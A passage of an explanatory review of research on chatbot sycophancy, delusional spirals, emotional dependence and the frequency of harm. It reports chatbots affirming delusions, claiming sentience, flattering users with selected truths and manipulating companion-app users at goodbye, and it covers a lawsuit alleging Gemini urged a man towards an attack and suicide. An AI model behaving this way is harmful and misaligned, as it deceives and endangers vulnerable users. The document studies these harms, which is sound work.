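odds of the false answer after the reply = odds before × P(reply if the false answer is right) / P(reply if the true answer is right)

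A reply that supports the false answer multiplies the user's odds on that answer by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and a reply that supports the true answer divides them by 1.5. Twelve replies in a row that support the false answer multiply the odds by about 130, which raises the user's confidence in it from 50% to more than 99%.

Such a run would be very unlikely with an impartial chatbot, but sycophancy makes each reply depend on what the user already believes. If c is the user's confidence in the false answer, the next reply supports that answer with probability s × c + (1 − s) × 0.4. With s at 0.8, the probabilities are as follows.

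| False-leaning replies so far, in a row | Confidence in the false answer | Chance that the next reply supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 48% |
| 1 | 60% | 56% |
| 3 | 77% | 70% |
| 6 | 92% | 82% |
| 12 | 99% | 87% |

The chatbot's replies lean slightly towards the truth at first, but after a single misleading reply, the false belief is more likely to grow than to shrink. The same process can also entrench a true belief, because the chatbot aims only to agree with the user.

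Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted those in which the user became at least 99% confident in the false answer. Almost none did with an impartial chatbot, and half did with a completely sycophantic one. Even when only a tenth of the replies were sycophantic, the rate was significantly higher than with the impartial chatbot. The researchers estimated that real chatbots are sycophantic 50% to 70% of the time, based on a benchmark called SycEval. That estimate looks too high for this purpose because it includes cases in which a model gave up a wrong answer for a right one. Models in the same benchmark gave up a correct answer to please the user in only about 15% of cases, as Au Yeung and colleagues note in *An Echo Chamber of One*. The main result from Chandra and colleagues still holds at this lower level, since they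 found an increase even at 10%.

The researchers then tried two remedies. The first was a chatbot that never makes anything up but still picks the fact the user will like. A fact chosen at random has a 40% chance of supporting the false answer, but when the chatbot has two facts to choose from, the chance that at least one supports it is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. Spirals became less common but didn't stop, because a one-sided selection of true statements can support a false conclusion.

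The second remedy was to warn users about sycophancy, so that they had to judge how sycophantic the chatbot was as well as which answer was right. This helps a great deal when sycophancy is extreme, because users soon notice that the chatbot agrees with everything. At moderate levels, many replies really are informative, so it would be irrational to ignore them all, and users can mistake a run of flattering replies for evidence. Warned users spiralled much less often than unwarned ones, but still significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of the replies were sycophantic. The chatbot that flattered users with selected truths fooled warned users more often than the one that made things up, probably because selection is harder to detect. This matches what happened to Brooks, who came to suspect that ChatGPT was flattering him and carried on anyway.

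The model shows that a spiral doesn't require bad reasoning, but it leaves out friends, doctors and all other sources of information. And since an ideal Bayesian would abandon the false belief given enough contrary evidence, the model explains how someone reaches a mistaken conviction rather than why a person with a delusion keeps it. A stubborn person who gives no weight to anything a chatbot tells them would never spiral, so the model's user isn't quite the upper limit on how well people can resist that Chandra and colleagues take it to be.

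### Chat logs from people who spiralled

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm, many of them members of the Human Line Project. The logs contained 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o. The researchers defined 28 behaviours and had a language model label every message. In a sample, its labels matched the majority human label 77.9% of the time.

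The users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of theirs, and in 37.5% they attached grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. More than 70% of chatbot messages showed some form of sycophancy, but this category includes summarising what the user has just written, which a good listener also does. More worryingly, the chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7% of the 82 cases where users expressed thoughts of harming others.

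These are logs from people who came to harm, with no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well. Researchers can use them to describe a spiral, but not to estimate how often the same flattery does no damage or to determine whether the chatbot was leading the user or the reverse.

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used nearly the same data to test whether chatbots only echo their users' delusions. Their statistical model uses earlier delusional messages, whose influence fades over time, to predict whether the next message will endorse a delusion. They then removed the chatbot's influence on the user from the model. If chatbots only echoed their users, this should have made little difference to how well the model predicted users' messages, but its predictions became significantly worse.

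A delusional message from a user had a strong effect on the chatbot, but it halved within about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker and lasted nearly twice as long. The chatbot's effect on itself was the largest on average and roughly tripled the odds that its next message would be delusional. Sycophancy is therefore only part of the problem. Once a chatbot has called a theory revolutionary, it tends to keep doing so, even after the user begins to doubt it.

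Mehta and colleagues are careful not to claim that this proves causation. Suppose a user becomes more manic during a night without sleep. The chatbot's messages reflect the change, and an hour later the mania has made the user's messages worse. The chatbot's messages would then help to predict the user's even if they had no effect on them. The model accounts for the user's earlier messages, but only by whether each was delusional, and it does not include sleep or mood.

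### Jonathan Gavalas and Gemini

Who was leading the conversation is a central question in a lawsuit over the death of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida who died by suicide on 2 October 2025. His father, Joel, sued Google in federal court in California in March 2026. *Google Sued Over Gemini AI Chatbot's Alleged Role in Man's Suicide* (Agraz, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges Gavalas came to believe Gemini was a conscious being trapped in a robotic body near Miami International Airport. The chatbot allegedly persuaded him that they were in love and that he had to free it, and sent him to the airport to stage a mass-casualty attack.

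The complaint also alleges that Gemini told Gavalas he was under federal investigation and that his father was a "foreign intelligence asset", according to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man's death by suicide and 'mass casualty' attempt*. When the airport mission failed, Gemini allegedly urged him to take his own life. All this allegedly took about seven weeks, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Google Gemini Chatbot Urged Florida Man to End His Life*, which describes the complaint. Google responded that Gemini had made clear it was an AI and had referred Gavalas to a crisis line many times.

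Both accounts could be true, because a disclaimer does little for a user who believes that the chatbot's captors are forcing it to deny its consciousness. If the allegation about Gavalas's father is accurate, it may be the most damaging in the complaint, because it would mean that the chatbot turned Gavalas against someone who might have helped him. Persecutory beliefs can also endanger the people they are about, as in the case of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother after long conversations with ChatGPT.

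The full logs could show whether Gavalas or Gemini first brought up the robotic body, the investigation and the attack. Even if Gavalas did, Gemini's acceptance and elaboration of his delusion would be a serious problem. But if Gemini introduced these ideas, it would be much harder to argue that the chatbot merely reflected an illness he already had.

### How newer models respond

The complaint names the model as Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Miami Herald reports. Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) had tested that model for this failure shortly before Gavalas died. Their paper, *The Psychogenic Machine*, introduced Psychosis-bench, a set of 16 scripted conversations of 12 user messages each. The simulated user starts with loneliness or curiosity, develops a delusion and ends by asking for help with something dangerous. Another language model scores each reply from 0 (challenges the delusion)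 to 2 (agrees with it or builds on it).

Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 1.26, GPT-4o 1.08 and GPT-5 0.42. Claude Sonnet 4 did best with 0.26. In about 40% of the conversations across the eight models tested, the model never suggested that the user seek help. The models did worse when the user hinted at a delusion or a dangerous plan than when the user stated it openly. This is a serious weakness, because people who hold a delusion seldom present it as one. The test is not direct evidence about Gavalas's own conversations, and newer models have replaced all eight.

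*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test that uses real conversations. It took 589 excerpts from the chat logs of 18 people who had spiralled into delusional beliefs, gave a newer model each excerpt up to a given user message, and scored the model's reply. The table below gives the share of replies with delusional content (including claims of sentience), with expressions of a personal bond, and with help or encouragement for self-harm or violence.

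| Source of the replies | Delusional content | Personal bond | Facilitates harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversations | 86.2% | 67.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 11.1% | under 1% |
| Grok 4.20 (non-reasoning) | 70.0% | 53.4% | 11.6% |

OpenAI's newer GPT-5.4 produced delusional content less than a third as often as GPT-4o did on the same material. xAI's Grok 4.20 was only a little better than the original conversations. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 expressed a personal bond in 27.0% of its replies, twice as often as the smaller Haiku 4.5. All these companies have released newer models since, so the scores show how widely chatbots differed in mid-2026 rather than how any of them behaves today.

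GPT-4o did much better when retested than in the original conversations, most of which it had produced. This is partly because the researchers had picked the worst passages, and a second attempt at those would usually look better. The test also left out persistent memory and the company's hidden instructions, so it may underestimate how badly a chatbot behaves with a real user.

Longer conversations produced worse responses here too. When the researchers put 350 earlier messages before an excerpt, the rate at which the model failed to discourage self-harm in a suicidal user rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. OpenAI had admitted in 2025 that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, and this result is evidence from outside the company that the problem continued in later models.

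The subject of the conversation also matters. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues found in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) that GPT-5 in the ChatGPT app scored about 2 overall for harmful behaviour, compared with nearly 7 for GPT-4o. But in open-ended intellectual conversations, GPT-5 behaved much more like GPT-4o. Brooks's spiral began with such a conversation, and a filter that looks for signs of distress would not flag a cheerful discussion of mathematics.

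### Whether chatbots are different from radio and television

Sceptics point out that people have long had delusions about new technology. In 1919 the psychoanalyst Victor Tausk described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them. Later patients believed that the radio and television were sending them secret messages. Nobody concludes from this that radio causes schizophrenia, and in a 2025 commentary the Swedish psychologists Per Carlbring and Gerhard Andersson argued that "AI psychosis" is not a new threat. On this view, Irwin and Gavalas would have become ill anyway, with delusions about something else. A better reply from the chatbot might not have helped them, since contradicting a delusion often fails.

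The themes of the delusions fit this view but don't prove it. Morrin and colleagues found delusions in 102 reports, and the most common belief, in 46% of them, was that the AI was conscious. That result would be expected if people build delusions out of whatever is around them, but also if chatbots repeatedly claim to be conscious, as the ones in the chat logs did.

The most important difference between a chatbot and a radio is that a chatbot answers the particular person, agrees with them, and adds details they had not thought of. A radio broadcasts the same programme to everyone, so a listener who hears a secret message in it has supplied the message. Talking to a chatbot is therefore more like the rare condition called *folie à deux*, in which one person comes to share another's delusion and each keeps the other's belief alive. This is a good reason to expect chatbots to have more influence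 than radio, but it doesn't show how much more.

Researchers could use psychiatric records to distinguish between the two views. If chatbots only supply the theme of delusions, the number of people who develop psychosis should stay the same while more of their delusions involve AI. If chatbots trigger illness, that number should rise, most sharply among heavy users. If they worsen existing illness, known patients who use them should relapse more often or stay ill for longer.

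Changes to the chatbots offer another way to test whether sycophancy contributes to delusions. In April 2025, OpenAI released an unusually sycophantic update of GPT-4o and extended ChatGPT's memory across conversations. Many of the dated cases that Morrin and colleagues collected began between that month and September, as one would expect if sycophancy contributes. But fewer than half of the reports gave a date, and the survey opened that August, when people remembered recent cases best and the press had just begun to cover the subject. It would be stronger evidence if new cases fell after a company made its chatbot less sycophantic, while the number of users kept growing.

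An experiment would provide the best evidence, but no ethics board would let researchers encourage a delusion in a vulnerable person. Researchers could instead randomly give some users an extra safeguard, such as a second model that reads the conversation afresh and questions the belief, as Gemini did for Brooks. The simulations in *AI Psychosis* (2026) suggest that such a safeguard could work, since delusional language grew much less when the chatbot adapted its replies to signs of delusion in the user's messages. If fewer of the users with the safeguard then became ill, sceptics would have strong evidence that the replies had made a difference.

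## Emotional dependence on chatbots

Many users come to feel that they can't do without a chatbot, even though they never lose touch with reality. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of relationships with AI companions, one participant felt sad about confiding in an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". Lonely people often feel this kind of sadness, and it doesn't by itself make someone dependent.

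### Dependence, heavy use, affection and habit

Emotional dependence is reliance on a chatbot that the user cannot easily reduce and that displaces other people or activities. Both conditions must be met, so heavy use, fondness or habit alone does not qualify. A programmer who keeps ChatGPT open for eight hours a day is not dependent if she doesn't miss it over the weekend. Nor is a teenager who is fond of a Character.AI persona but sees friends as often as before, or a man who asks a chatbot about the weather every morning but could stop without distress.

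Even a daily habit of talking to a companion chatbot is weak evidence of dependence. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a trial in which people either chatted with Replika or played word games for 21 days. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the trial had 183 participants and that, four weeks after it ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika.

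Dependence is harder to judge when a lonely user feels better but sees friends less. Suppose a widower starts talking to a companion chatbot every evening, feels less lonely, and stops going to his weekly card game. If he would gladly go back when a friend called, he is not dependent, though giving up the game may be unwise. If he has tried to go back and can't face an evening without the chatbot, he is dependent, even though he feels better than he did before. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites research that found such "satisfied dependents" among companion chatbot users, who reported less loneliness but scored higher on problematic use.

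It can also be difficult to tell whether a chatbot displaced time with other people. The card game might have broken up before the chatbot filled the gap. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who kept up more intensive or personal use had lower wellbeing, and spending less time with people face to face accounted for most of the link. But the researchers measured that time and the later wellbeing in the same survey. The same pattern would appear if people became unhappy, withdrew from their friends and then turned to a chatbot.

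### The trial by MIT and OpenAI

A randomised trial can avoid this problem, but only for the factors that the researchers assign. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three versions of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal topics, non-personal topics or anything the user liked).

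Questionnaires measured loneliness on a scale of 1 to 4 and contact with other people on a scale of 0 to 5. A scale of 1 to 5 measured emotional dependence, which covered distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. Another scale measured problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

The table gives regression coefficients for scores at the end of the trial, adjusted for scores at the start. A negative number means less loneliness or less dependence. The last row uses a different unit from the others, so only its direction is comparable.

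| Comparison | Assigned at random? | Loneliness | Emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice rather than text | Yes | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Engaging voice rather than text | Yes | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| Personal rather than open-ended topics | Yes | +0.03 | −0.06 |
| More time per day | No | +0.03 | +0.10 |

Participants chose how long to talk, and their daily averages ranged from one minute to nearly 28. Those who talked longer ended up lonelier and more dependent, and they saw less of other people. Longer use may have caused this, but something else may have caused both. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week would have become lonelier and had more reason to talk to a chatbot.

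The first three rows are better evidence of cause and effect, because participants were randomly assigned to a version. However, Fang and colleagues adjusted these figures for time spent, and the version affected that time. People with the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day on average, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. If longer use increases dependence, the adjustment hides some of the harm done by a voice that keeps people talking. The figures therefore compare people who used the two versions for the same length of time, whereas a company deciding whether to add a voice needs to know the total effect, including any effect of longer use.

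Across all the groups, loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did contact with other people. Every participant used a chatbot, so the researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the time of year, caused these changes. Dependence was also rare to begin with. The average score after the first week was 1.45 out of 5, and more than 70% of participants had never used a companion chatbot. The trial therefore provides evidence about ordinary adults who use ChatGPT for a few minutes a day, but little about people who talk to a companion chatbot for hours.

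### Chatbots that seek a relationship

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial in which researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford varied the chatbot's warmth directly. They first identified a pattern in the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1, that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour, in which the model expresses feelings, talks about itself and shows an interest in the user. Adding this pattern (a "steering vector") made the replies warmer and subtracting it made them colder, so the researchers could control the degree of warmth. They made five versions and randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of them every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or politics. A separate group of 1,506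 had a single conversation.

The researchers tested whether people can come to want a chatbot more while liking it less, as happens in addiction. At the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But people were sadder when conversations with the warm versions ended than when those with the cold ones did, by 6 points on average. This sadness grew over the month, mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose access. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future. Attachment was strongest with a moderately warm version, because the warmest put some people off. The typical chatbot released in 2025 was a little less warm than that version.

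Overall, 23% of participants came to want the AI more over the month while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate one additional person with this pattern for every 23 who used a warm chatbot rather than a cold one. That implies rates of roughly 25% and 21%, so most warm-chatbot users with this pattern would probably have shown it with a cold chatbot too. When a warm chatbot was combined with personal conversations, there was one additional case for every 11 people, which is more worrying because companion apps offer that combination.

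These findings do not amount to emotional dependence as defined here. The trial measured "wanting" as sadness at the end of a conversation and did not test whether participants could stop. It found no sign of displacement, since the warm versions had no measurable effect on loneliness or social ties, and no effect on depression, anxiety or general wellbeing. The trial does show that a design choice can produce an early component of dependence in ordinary people within a month, with no lasting benefit to offset it.

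### Features that keep users talking

Some companion apps also pressure users to stay when they say goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested six apps by having a language model play the user. The model said goodbye after four exchanges, and two people classified the apps' replies, 200 from each app. Some replies ignored the goodbye or pressed the user with questions. Others suggested that leaving would hurt the companion, hinted at something the user would miss, or described the companion holding the user back. Five of the six apps used such tactics. The exception was Flourish, a wellbeing app.

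In follow-up experiments, these replies kept people in the conversation longer. Participants stayed mainly out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment, so a company that measures success by time spent could mistake irritation for satisfaction. Staying for a few more messages is far from dependence, and the researchers didn't follow anyone for months to see whether the tactics led to it.

The experimental evidence that persistent memory causes attachment to chatbots is weak, though it seems a likely cause. Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. Those participants saw it as slightly more like a friend, but memory had little effect on most other outcomes. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind trial, 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Their feelings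 of closeness depended more on repeated conversations than on whether the chatbot knew anything about them. Memory might matter more after a year, when the chatbot has more to remember.

Sycophancy has clearer effects. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. Those with the agreeable chatbot became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its replies more highly and rated their likelihood of returning with similar questions about 13% higher.

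The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to this stated intention to return, which people would also have after seeing a good doctor. The experiment also had no neutral chatbot, so the difference may partly reflect people's dislike of being told off.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. By the end, people with the sycophantic version were almost as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, but spent just as much time with other people.

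These participants don't count as dependent if dependence is defined by displacement, because the chatbot hadn't replaced anyone in their lives. Yet a chatbot that always responds with understanding could make friends seem like hard work long before a user stops seeing them and meets that definition. Letting users choose a chatbot's style may not help much. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 other people try all three styles without labels, 54.6% preferred to continue with the sycophantic one.

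### Evidence of benefit

Talking to a companion chatbot can relieve loneliness, at least for a while. In one experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants used a chatbot every day for a week and rated their loneliness before and after each session. Their ratings were about a fifth lower afterwards, on average. But loneliness also declined over the week in a comparison group that didn't use the chatbot. The researchers suggest that the daily questions may have felt caring.

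Longer trials with a more demanding comparison have been less encouraging. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which 296 first-semester students each texted another new student, talked to a supportive chatbot or wrote a one-sentence diary entry every day. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the diary. The trial that compared Replika with word games found no significant effect on loneliness either. Osmonbekov's *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (2026) reports on a much larger four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, which suggests that chatbot conversations may even leave people lonelier.

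The results are compatible if a conversation lifts someone's mood for an hour or so but does little for the weeks that follow. Kirk and colleagues similarly found that the warm chatbots improved people's mood right after a conversation, but by less as the month went on. An hour's relief still matters to a person who is awake and miserable at three in the morning. The comparison with a friendly fellow student is a fair test, but it isn't much use to someone who has nobody to text.

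The strongest evidence of benefit comes from a chatbot designed for treatment. In March 2025, Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College published a trial of Therabot, a chatbot they had trained on conversations written to reflect good therapeutic practice. The 210 participants had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks while the rest stayed on a waiting list. Among Therabot users, depression symptoms fell by 51% on average and anxiety symptoms by 31%, larger improvements than in the waiting-list group.

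The trial compared Therabot with a waiting list. People on a waiting list know they are not being treated, which tends to make any treatment look better, and a comparison with a human therapist or an ordinary chatbot would have been a harder test. Staff also monitored the conversations and could step in when someone was in danger. The trial measured symptoms rather than dependence, so some people who recovered may have found it hard to stop using Therabot. Still, the participants had serious symptoms and many would otherwise have had no treatment, so the results are a good argument against treating all emotional conversations with chatbots as harmful.

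These benefits don't carry over to general assistants, however. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Three-quarters of those who discussed their health, career or relationships later said they had followed its advice. Two to three weeks after the conversation, their wellbeing was no better than that of people who had talked to it about their hobbies. Benefits are more plausible when a chatbot steers people towards specific exercises, as Flourish does. In a six-week trial of that app, reported in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students had some gains in positive mood.

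### Losing access to a chatbot

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what chatbots displace by paying 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked the main services. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and met more people in person. Their mood and general wellbeing did not change.

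Most of these people used ChatGPT for work and practical questions rather than company. Some said that without it they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. So a chatbot can displace human contact without any emotional bond, by answering questions that people used to ask one another. The effect on loneliness did not depend on how much time people had been spending on AI each day, which is a reason to be cautious about the correlation with time in the MIT and OpenAI trial.

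The effect is small, and uneven dropout could have distorted it. In the one-day group, 26% dropped out before the end, compared with 14% of the two-week group. More importantly, Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and anyone seriously dependent would probably have refused.

OpenAI unintentionally ran a much harsher version of this experiment when it withdrew GPT-4o. On 7 August 2025, it launched GPT-5 and removed the older model from ChatGPT without warning. Users protested in large numbers, and some wrote that they had lost a friend or a partner. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, acknowledged how attached people were to particular models, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. It removed the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose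 GPT-4o on a given day, but given the size of ChatGPT's audience, that could still mean hundreds of thousands of people. Users again protested and mourned the model publicly.

Users' distress at the withdrawal of GPT-4o was real and had precedents. *Irresponsible Counselors* cites a study in which Replika users reported intense feelings of loss after company policies or technical changes abruptly altered or ended their relationship with the chatbot. The protests over GPT-4o can't show how common such attachment is, because the people who post about a lost chatbot are the ones who mind most. Users also protested for different reasons. Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts about the withdrawal and found that some users had lost a companion, while others had lost a tool they had built their work on. Many also resented having no choice.

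Grief isn't proof of dependence either. People grieve for pets and for friends who move away, and their grief doesn't show that those relationships were bad for them. To show that GPT-4o's users were dependent, researchers would need to know whether the users had tried and failed to cut down, and which people or activities the chatbot had displaced. The trial by Kirk and colleagues is better evidence on how attachment forms, because its participants had not chosen their chatbot. After a month, 44% of them chose to say goodbye to it before leaving.

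The protests suggest that removing GPT-4o overnight was a risk to the users who relied on it most, even if retiring it made ChatGPT safer. Some of them may have had nobody else to talk to. A company can reduce that risk when it withdraws a model by giving notice and helping users find support elsewhere. It could also ask them a few months later whether they had replaced the model with people or with another chatbot.

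## How often harm occurs and whether the chatbot caused it

Nobody knows how many people chatbots have harmed. The plaintiffs and the people in press reports are a tiny fraction of all users, and no health authority keeps a count. In October 2025, OpenAI published the closest substitute, a set of estimates about what its users write.

### Users who show signs of distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the share of weekly users who showed each of three kinds of sign, at a time when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. The last column of the table applies the same shares to the 1.2 billion users in December 2026, but only as an illustration, because the models and their users have both changed.

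| Sign in a given week | Share of users | Out of 800 million | Out of 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

Some users show more than one sign, so adding up the rows would count them more than once. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, gave a higher number of users but no new rates.

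OpenAI made the estimates by writing detailed guides to each kind of conversation and measuring how much of ChatGPT's traffic matched them. Accurate measurement is difficult when the condition is rare. Suppose that 700 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the software finds 90% of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. For every million users, it would flag 630 correctly and 999 wrongly, so the raw count would be more than twice the true number. OpenAI acknowledged that it has to tolerate some false alarms to find enough real cases and warned that its estimates might change materially, but it gave no error rates that would let outsiders correct them.

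Even a perfect count would measure signs of possible harm, not actual injuries. A man who tells ChatGPT that he is planning suicide may have felt that way for years, and the conversation may have helped him, harmed him or made no difference. In US government surveys, about one adult in 20 says they seriously considered suicide in the past year, so a service as large as ChatGPT will receive many such messages. The estimates also miss people who came to harm but whose messages didn't show it.

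A weekly rate is also a poor guide to the yearly rate. The yearly share would be 0.15% if the same people showed suicidal signs every week, and nearly 8% if they were different people each week. The actual share is somewhere in between, and only OpenAI can work it out.

Surveys of users produce much higher numbers than OpenAI's estimates. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review of research, cites a survey of 3,466 US adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. Self-reports like these can be unreliable, since some teenagers give shocking answers for fun. OpenAI's estimates don't contradict the survey, because OpenAI counted what users wrote and the survey was about what chatbots replied.

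### Suicides to expect without any effect from ChatGPT

Many people who use ChatGPT would die by suicide even if it had no effect on them. ChatGPT had 67.7 million weekly users in the United States in August 2025, according to the plaintiffs' petition to group their California cases, which is attached to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). The petition appears to have taken the number from a statistics website, so it is approximate. The US suicide rate is about 14 per 100,000 people a year. If ChatGPT users died at that rate, the expected number of deaths would be:

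67,700,000 × 14 / 100,000 ≈ 9,500 a year, or 26 a day

The true figure could be much higher or lower, because ChatGPT's users differ from the general population in age and other factors that affect suicide risk.

So it isn't surprising that someone who died by suicide had been using ChatGPT. If only one in ten of these 9,500 people had confided in it, families could find about 950 conversations about suicide every year, some with a bad reply. Many deaths would follow such conversations by chance, so the timing is weak evidence that a conversation caused a death, even though a parent who finds one will naturally see it as the cause. The content of the conversation is better evidence. For example, Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT gave him information about the method he used, which chance couldn't explain if the allegation is true.

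The same calculation doesn't show that ChatGPT is harmless, because it assumes that the product has no effect. If ChatGPT instead raised the suicide rate among its US users by 5%, there would be about 470 more deaths a year, roughly 1% of all US suicides. The national total has sometimes changed by more than a thousand from one year to the next, so nobody would notice the increase in the national statistics.

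### Psychiatric records in Denmark and Tennessee

Medical records avoid some of these problems because a clinician has examined the patient. The psychiatrist Søren Østergaard and two colleagues searched the records of almost 54,000 people who had contact with psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 alternative spellings, and found at least one of these terms in the notes of 126 patients. Two of them read each note to judge whether it was compatible with harm.

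Aarhus University's *New research* reports that researchers judged chatbot use harmful for 38 patients. The most common problems were delusions (11 patients), suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. In one kind of case, a patient with an eating disorder used a chatbot to help restrict calories, a harm that has received far less attention than psychosis. The researchers also found 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, such as for company or to understand their illness.

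The 38 patients can't be used to calculate a rate of harm, because clinicians didn't routinely ask about chatbots and the search would have missed notes that mentioned only Gemini or Replika. The notes also don't show what would have happened to the patients without the chatbot. Mentions became more frequent over the period, but that could be because more patients used chatbots or because more clinicians had read about the problem.

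A newer American study covers more patients but only psychosis. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, from December 2022 to April 2026. They found 28 patients with a psychotic disorder whose chatbot use had apparently made their psychosis worse, or 0.013% of the total. The researchers consider this consistent with OpenAI's estimates, but the comparison means little because their figure is the share of patients with a recorded problem over more than three years, while OpenAI's is the share of users who show possible signs in a single week.

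The Vanderbilt figure of 28 patients across the whole centre over three years is probably too low. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*, a Becker's Behavioral Health summary of a New York Times investigation, mentions one psychologist at the centre who had seen seven patients in one year whose delusions escalated after long conversations with AI.

Seventeen of the 28 patients (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 psychotic patients whose notes mentioned harmless chatbot use. This may mean people are most vulnerable early in the illness. But clinicians also take a fuller history from a new patient, so they may be more likely to hear about the chatbot. A first psychotic episode also doesn't mean the patient had been well before, since 25 of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication and 24 had already had outpatient treatment. The researchers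 judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and set off new ones in a previously healthy person in only 3.

### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

Companies can look for harm in their usage logs. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025 to find out how often a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, judgments of value or actions. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". To protect users' privacy, the researchers read summaries instead of the conversations.

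About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion or made something up. In about one in 2,100 (0.048%), the user appeared to have accepted a distorted belief, and some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Most expressed no regret. Claude most often erred by validating what the user already believed, and seldom invented anything. Users rated the riskier conversations more favourably than average, so a company that relied on ratings to find harmful conversations would tend to miss them.

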